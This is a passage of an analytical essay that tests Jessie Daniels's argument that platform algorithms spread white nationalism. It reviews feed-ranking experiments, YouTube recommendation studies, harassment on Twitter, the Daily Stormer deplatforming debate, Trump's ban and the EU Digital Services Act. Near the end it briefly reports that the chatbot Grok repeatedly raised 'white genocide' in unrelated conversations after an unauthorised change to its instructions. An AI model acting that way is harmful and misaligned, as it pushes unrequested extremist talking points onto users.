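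Berger describes one case that fits Daniels's claim about software better than either of her own examples. In October 2015 a small group of white nationalist sympathisers together posted a large number of tweets calling for a boycott of the new *Star Wars* film as "anti-white". They got their hashtag onto Twitter's automated list of trending topics, which made a burst of activity by a few people look like public opinion, and news outlets spread it further by covering it.

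### Experiments on ranked feeds

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users on the old chronological one, which provides a baseline that Daniels's essay lacks. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), most of them Twitter employees, compared how far politicians' posts travelled among users with the ranked feed and among nearly two million daily users without it. In six of the seven countries they studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. They found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones. But they studied elected politicians and news outlets, not anonymous white nationalists. Twitter has also changed its owner and its algorithm since then, so the result describes an older system.

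The strongest evidence that the ranking on X (formerly Twitter) can change political opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues' *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm* (2026). In 2023 they randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one moved opinions to the right on some current issues. It made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. The switch didn't measurably change which party they identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

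Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect. The researchers think this is because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after returning to the chronological feed. If so, this also helps explain an earlier null result. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied more than 20,000 users each of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election. They moved some of them to chronological feeds for three months, left the rest on the ranked feed, and found no significant difference in polarisation. They tested only the effect of turning ranking off for people it had already been influencing for years.

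This is close to the mechanism Daniels describes, in which software introduces people to a political community and they stay connected to it. But the community in the experiment was made up of conservative activists, and the experiment did not measure support for white nationalism.

*Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,256 X users installed a browser extension during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved them down some users' feeds and up others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. The change was small, but it came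 from only ten days of reordering posts that were already in people's feeds.

Twitter's ranking algorithm seems to favour hostile posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts it chose for several hundred users in early 2023 with those they would have seen in a chronological feed. Among political posts, 62 per cent of the algorithm's choices expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent in the chronological feed, and 46 per cent attacked the other side, compared with 38 per cent. Users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose. A racist meme designed to provoke replies would probably do well under such a system, though nobody tested that on Twitter in 2016.

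### Whether recommendations lead people to extremists

None of these experiments tests whether a platform sends people to extremist material they weren't looking for. The best evidence on that is from YouTube. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tracked the browsing of 1,181 Americans in 2020 and surveyed their attitudes. Most views of extremist channels came from a small group with high racial and gender resentment. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, and people who did not subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

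Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) used bots to separate the effect of viewers' choices from that of YouTube's recommendations. Each bot first copied a real person's viewing history, then either kept copying that person or followed the recommendations. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the real people had, and the gap was widest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

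Both studies came after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content, so they can't rule out that the 2016 system promoted it. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2025) ran 120 automated accounts on X during the 2024 campaign and found that new accounts following nobody still got a right-leaning feed. X's software was therefore showing politically slanted feeds to people who hadn't asked for them, but a feed can lean right without containing any white nationalism.

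### Demand and partisan media

If recommendations mostly serve people who already want extremist material, it is more important to explain that demand than the software. Munger and Phillips (2022) argue this in *Right-Wing YouTube*, saying that YouTube made it easier to supply far-right videos to people whom existing media had not served. They found that viewing of the most extreme channels had been falling since 2017, well before the company changed its recommendations. Angela Nagle looks for the source of the demand in a culture of transgression on 4chan. She claims that the alt-right defeated the mainstream media, but Shine (2017), reviewing her book in *Not with a Bang, but a Retweet*, doubts this because a meme needs those media to become ubiquitous.

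Existing demand for racist content is less of a problem for Daniels's argument than it seems, because she already assumes some of it. She writes that algorithms deliver results to people "who seek confirmation for racist notions". A platform can also bring more existing racists into public view, and make them more useful to one another, without converting anybody. Her claim that algorithms connect newcomers to "like-minded racists" is harder to support. The YouTube studies suggest that this was rare by 2020, and she has no data for 2016.

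The argument about partisan media comes from Benkler, Faris and colleagues (2017), a work Daniels recommends. They studied 1.25 million stories from the 2016 election and how people shared them on Twitter and Facebook. They found a separate right-wing media network centred on Breitbart, a site whose former chairman, Steve Bannon, called it the platform of the alt-right. They found no equally insulated network on the left. Because both sides used the same platforms, they argued that technology could not be the main cause of the difference. A later study from the same project, which Phillips summarises, found that far-right outlets had set much of the mainstream agenda, but only because large centre-left outlets repeated their stories.

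The comparison between left and right is powerful but not decisive. The same ranking system can affect two movements differently if one produces more of what it rewards, and Twitter's own 2021 study found such a difference in several countries. Daniels could also reply that white nationalists were unusually quick to exploit new media, as she argues in calling them "innovation opportunists." Even so, her essay gives no way to separate the algorithm's contribution from that of Breitbart or cable news. She mentions both, along with the $10 million that the donor Rebekah Mercer put into Breitbart, but treats them as aiding the algorithm. For Pepe and the "white genocide" retweets, the evidence that can be dated instead supports the view that people with audiences did most of the spreading and Twitter helped them do it quickly and easily.

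## What Daniels asks of platforms, and what they did

In her October 2017 essay for DAME, Daniels writes more about harassment than about ranking, and she blames the harassment on Twitter's design and business model. These complaints are easier to check than her claims about algorithms, because anyone with an account could see how blocking and search worked.

### Harassment on Twitter

Daniels argues that Twitter made abuse easy to send but laborious for its targets to deal with. A harasser could post an insult in seconds, while the target had to click several times to block each offending account.

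Her best-known example is Leslie Jones, a Black actor in the 2016 remake of *Ghostbusters*. After Milo Yiannopoulos attacked the film and Jones in a review for Breitbart, Twitter users sent her racist and sexist messages, including threats of rape and death. The abuse grew worse when Yiannopoulos began tweeting at her directly, and Jones left the site. Under pressure from the press and public, Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, permanently banned Yiannopoulos, and Jones came back. Daniels points out that Black women who weren't famous had faced the same abuse for years without any help from Dorsey.

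The writer Mikki Kendall was one of them. She told Daniels that she would log on to find 2,500 negative comments, and that one man pasted her image onto pictures of lynchings. Kendall eventually wrote her own software to find and block likely harassers. She also swapped profile pictures with a white man to see what would change. "Oh my God, it's so quiet!" she recalled. This was a single swap with no before-and-after count of messages, and Daniels doesn't report what the man received while using Kendall's picture. But if the abuse depended on the picture, Kendall could not have avoided it by posting differently.

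Search was another weakness. In June 2016, Jewish journalists reported that harassers were marking them as Jews by putting triple parentheses around their names. Twitter's search tool, like most, ignored punctuation, so nobody could look the symbol up. Daniels writes that Twitter could have made it searchable, or monitored it and closed the accounts that used it. But a searchable symbol would have helped harassers find targets, and closing every account that used it would also have punished the many Jewish users who had put the parentheses around their own names in defiance.

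Daniels also blames anonymity. Unlike Facebook, Twitter didn't require real names, and it allowed automated accounts. In November 2016 Andrew Anglin of The Daily Stormer told his readers to create fake accounts posing as Black people. He claimed that more than 1,000 already existed, but that number is a propagandist's boast. Daniels doesn't weigh this abuse against the protection anonymity offers people like Kendall, who moved after someone published her address.

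Daniels concludes that Twitter put traffic and its investors' returns before everything else. She quotes Yonatan Zunger, a former Google engineer, as saying that "Twitter chose to optimize for traffic at the expense of user experience", but she cites no Twitter employee or internal document. She also reports that Twitter struggled to attract buyers and advertisers because of its toxic content, so racism was also costing the company money. She allows for this by saying that tolerating white supremacists seemed good for profits "at least in the short term".

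Kendall suggested to Daniels that Twitter's executives were "experiencing a whole other Twitter". That explanation is closer to the idea of a race-less internet, which Daniels emphasises in her *Contexts* essay. Executives who don't see the abuse might act once someone shows it to them, but those who profit from it need another reason to stop.

### Charlottesville and The Daily Stormer

On the evening of 11 August 2017, white nationalists carrying torches marched in Charlottesville in defence of a statue of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee. They gathered again on 12 August for the "Unite the Right" rally, and James Alex Fields Jr. drove his car into a crowd of counter-protesters. He killed Heather Heyer and injured more than 30 other people, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ohio Man Sentenced to Life in Prison for Federal Hate Crimes*. Daniels misdates the attack to 13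 August.

Daniels writes that organisers planned the rally mostly online and that algorithms facilitated the violence, but she doesn't name an algorithm that brought anyone to Charlottesville. Fields admitted that he had used social media to promote white supremacist views, but that doesn't show how he came to hold those views or why he went to the rally.

After the attack, The Daily Stormer published an article insulting Heyer. GoDaddy, which had registered the site's web address, dropped the site, and Google did the same soon after the site moved there. Engadget (2017) reported that both companies said the site had incited violence. On 16 August, Cloudflare, which protects websites from floods of traffic meant to knock them offline, also dropped the site. Facebook and Twitter closed the accounts of known white nationalists, according to PBS News Hour. A legal commentator at Verdict (2017)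 concluded that the private companies that dropped The Daily Stormer had not violated its legal rights.

Cloudflare had long stayed neutral about its customers' content. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, decided to drop the Daily Stormer, then explained in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* why he considered that decision dangerous. He said the tipping point came when the people behind the site claimed that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. He also gave a blunter explanation, quoted by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF): "I woke up in a bad mood". He added that nobody should have the power to remove someone from the internet for such a reason.

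Prince worried that a controversial site could no longer survive online without a large network to protect it. Hackers had asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so that they could take The Daily Stormer down. Cloudflare already handled about 10 per cent of internet requests, and Prince expected a few companies like it to end up deciding what could stay online. He cared less about free speech, which he called a very American idea, than about due process, meaning that people should know the rules in advance and enforcers should apply them openly and consistently. He thought courts and legislators, but not companies, had the legitimacy to restrict content.

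The EFF, which Barlow had co-founded, objected more strongly. It warned in its newsletter that others would soon face any tactic that companies used against neo-Nazis, and said that GoDaddy and Google had followed no process. Its own cases from the previous decade supported this fear. When the US Chamber of Commerce complained about a parody website, an internet provider disconnected the site's host, which took hundreds of unrelated websites offline. An oil campaign group lost its site after a complaint from Shell. When Microsoft objected to one document in the Cryptome archive, the hosting company took down the whole archive because it could not remove just that file.

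In each of these cases the complaint came from a powerful corporation. The EFF argued that companies this far removed from the content can't tell good complaints from bad ones and give in to whoever applies the most pressure. Governments apply pressure too, and the EFF noted that people were already urging the US government to treat Black Lives Matter as a hate group. This should trouble readers who share Daniels's aims, because companies could use the power they now use against racists to silence antiracists.

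In *The Algorithmic Rise of the "Alt-Right"*, Daniels treats the objections of Prince and the EFF as echoes of Barlow's manifesto. She replies that neutrality already favours white nationalists, who exploit it. The abuse of Leslie Jones supports this. Twitter's inaction protected the speech of Jones's harassers and drove her off the site, so Twitter would have limited someone's speech whether or not it acted.

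But Daniels doesn't address the EFF's examples of wrongful takedowns. Her reply is stronger against Twitter, which could remove a single post or account, than against Cloudflare, which could only protect a whole site or expose it to attack. The dispute was also more about the infrastructure behind websites than about algorithms, since GoDaddy and Cloudflare didn't rank anything and Google was acting as a provider of web services, not as a search engine.

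### Why Twitter treated ISIS differently

Cox and Koebler (2019), in *Why Won't Twitter Treat White Supremacy Like ISIS?*, reported one possible reason why Twitter treated Islamic State supporters and white nationalists differently, as Berger had found. At a company meeting on 22 March 2019, an employee asked why Twitter had largely removed Islamic State propaganda but not white supremacist content. An executive answered that Twitter followed the law. A second employee, who worked on machine learning, added that aggressive filters also catch innocent accounts, such as Arabic-language broadcasters, and that society generally accepts such mistakes in the case of the Islamic State.

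In separate discussions that the reporters verified, the second employee said that similar filters for white supremacy might catch Republican politicians, and that the public would not accept this. If he was right, Twitter's staff saw the overlap between white supremacist and mainstream political posts and worried about the consequences of acting on it, so the company's problem wasn't a failure to see race. But this was one employee's view, and he gave no test results. Twitter said he had not described its policies or enforcement accurately.

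Later research supports his technical point but not the conclusion that Twitter could do little. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers to label 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022. Software could not reliably separate hate speech from posts that were merely offensive, so automatic removal would have deleted many legitimate posts or missed a lot of hate. But the software could rank tweets well enough to help human moderators, with about half the hateful tweets in the top 3.2 per cent of its ranking. The researchers estimated that Twitter could have prevented 80 per cent of exposure to English-language hate speech for about 1.3 per cent of its annual revenue.

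Five months later, 80 per cent of the hateful tweets were still online. With other differences taken into account, hateful tweets were hardly more likely to disappear than neutral ones, while scams were 29 percentage points more likely to do so. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, during those five months, so the result reflects decisions by both the old and the new management. It fits Daniels's view that Twitter had other priorities, but it doesn't show the motive. Twitter may have left the tweets online to save money, to avoid accusations of political bias or because it didn't care.

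### Racial literacy

The *Contexts* essay diagnoses a problem but offers no policy programme. Daniels proposed a remedy the following year in *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*, written with Mutale Nkonde, a policy analyst, and Darakhshan Mir, a computer scientist. The paper asks technology companies to develop "racial literacy", which has three parts. The intellectual part is understanding how structural racism works in algorithms and platforms, including the ideas that racism is a current problem and that people learn racial identities through social practice. The emotional part is the ability to handle racially stressful situations at work, and the paper describes five stages of it, from denying that there is a problem to committing to reduce the harm. The third part requires staff to turn this understanding into plans that reduce harm to communities of color.

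Daniels and colleagues favour diverse hiring but don't think companies can rely on it. They cite figures for Facebook showing that 2 per cent of employees were Black and 4 per cent Latinx. The few people of color companies hire often have to educate their colleagues about race on top of their own jobs. People in the industry also told them that talk of "diversity and inclusion" can be a way to avoid talking about race. They are more critical of training on implicit bias, or prejudice that people don't know they have. They write that two decades of using the idea to diagnose racial bias have "not paid off", and that treating bias as hard-wired leaves people with no way forward.

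They have little evidence that racial literacy works better. They say it has proved effective in medicine, but for this they cite a book on racial literacy in schools, a study of doctoral students and an article about a nursing school project. They give no outcome data from technology companies. Their next steps include an assessment tool and research on racial literacy in tech, so the proposal was at an early stage.

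Racial literacy might still help with some design decisions. Thakur (2026), in *How the Supreme Court and Big Tech Both Weaponize 'Race-Neutrality'*, cites a report that Facebook's software treated hate speech against white and Black people alike, although the abuse of people of color was more severe. Thakur adds that moderation systems sometimes misclassify posts in which people of color discuss racism as hate speech and remove them. A team trained to look for such errors would be more likely to catch them. But Thakur also suggests that Meta chose race-neutral systems partly to avoid conservative criticism, and training would not remove that motive. It also would not help much if Daniels was right in 2017 that Twitter put traffic first.

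In a talk for Data & Society during her 2018–19 fellowship there, Daniels warned that a lack of racial literacy would lead to "a high-tech Jim Crow", a segregated and unequal future that algorithms, AI and machine learning would automate and speed up. Jim Crow laws enforced racial segregation in the American South. She presented this high-tech version as the result of people failing to address race when they build technology.

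### Trump's ban and return

In the DAME essay, Daniels dismissed calls to ban Donald Trump as a thought experiment, because Twitter "can't afford to ban him". Twitter denied having such a motive, though it probably would have done so even if it had depended on Trump. In a 2018 statement quoted by The Desk (2021), it said that "no one person's account drives Twitter's growth" or influences its decisions, and that removing a world leader would hide information people should be able to debate.

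Twitter banned Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. It cited the risk of further incitement to violence. PBS noted that Twitter had long given Trump and other world leaders broad exemptions from its rules. Taken literally, Daniels's judgement was wrong, because the ban clearly didn't ruin the company. Musk paid about $44 billion for Twitter the next year, compared with the $13 billion valuation Daniels had given in 2017. But she was writing about a sitting president, and Twitter acted only after he had lost an election and had 12 days left in office. Her prediction that Twitter would tolerate him held for nearly all of his term, whether or not money was the reason.

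The ban lasted less than two years. Musk restored Trump's account on 19 November 2022 after 51.8 per cent of voters in a poll on the site agreed, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Musk restores Trump’s Twitter account after online poll* (2022). A few days later, after another poll, he announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts that had not broken the law or sent egregious spam (Fortune, 2022). Deciding by poll is far from the due process that Prince had wanted. In February 2025 the company, by then called X, agreed to pay about $10 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the ban, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Musk's X agrees to pay about US$10 mil to settle Trump's lawsuit* (2025).

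### X since the sale

Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured English-language hate speech on X from January 2022 to June 2023. They collected posts containing slurs and similar terms, then used software to filter out those that didn't seem hostile. The average weekly number of hateful posts was 50 per cent higher after Musk bought the site, while posts in a general sample rose by 8 per cent. Posts with a common racist slur rose by 42 per cent.

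Total likes on hateful posts rose by 70 per cent, but likes per post rose by only 13 per cent. Most of the extra likes therefore came from people posting more hate, with little sign that each post reached a much larger audience. The rise began just before Musk took over, and Hickey and colleagues don't attribute it to any policy of his. The amnesty came too late to have started the rise, though it may have helped sustain it. Their measure also captures white nationalism poorly, because antisemitic slurs were too rare in the data to compare and phrases such as "white genocide" contain no slur.

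On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Musk's company xAI had built into X, repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. If that is correct, the cause was human interference rather than algorithmic ranking.

There is some evidence that Twitter's automated trending list directed users to hostile discussions. In *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, Pournaki and Olbrich (2026) analysed more than 17 million tweets from German trending topics between 2021 and 2023. About a third portrayed someone as an enemy or demeaned them, a larger share than in a random sample of German tweets. But quarrels can make a topic trend by attracting a burst of posts, so the comparison doesn't show that the list made anyone more hostile.

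In the United States, Section 230 has mostly protected platforms from lawsuits over ranking. The European Union regulates ranking directly through the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to explain the main criteria their recommendation systems use. The largest platforms must also offer at least one version that doesn't rely on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including the spread of illegal hate speech. The duty to reduce risks is closer to what Daniels wants, because it makes companies look for harm before anyone complains. The option to switch off profiling may do less, because in the 2023 experiment on X, people who left the ranked feed kept following the activists it had led them to.

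In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. The fine was for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data, and did not address ranking. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok. It also extended an older investigation to cover whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of its recommendation systems, including its planned switch to one based on Grok.
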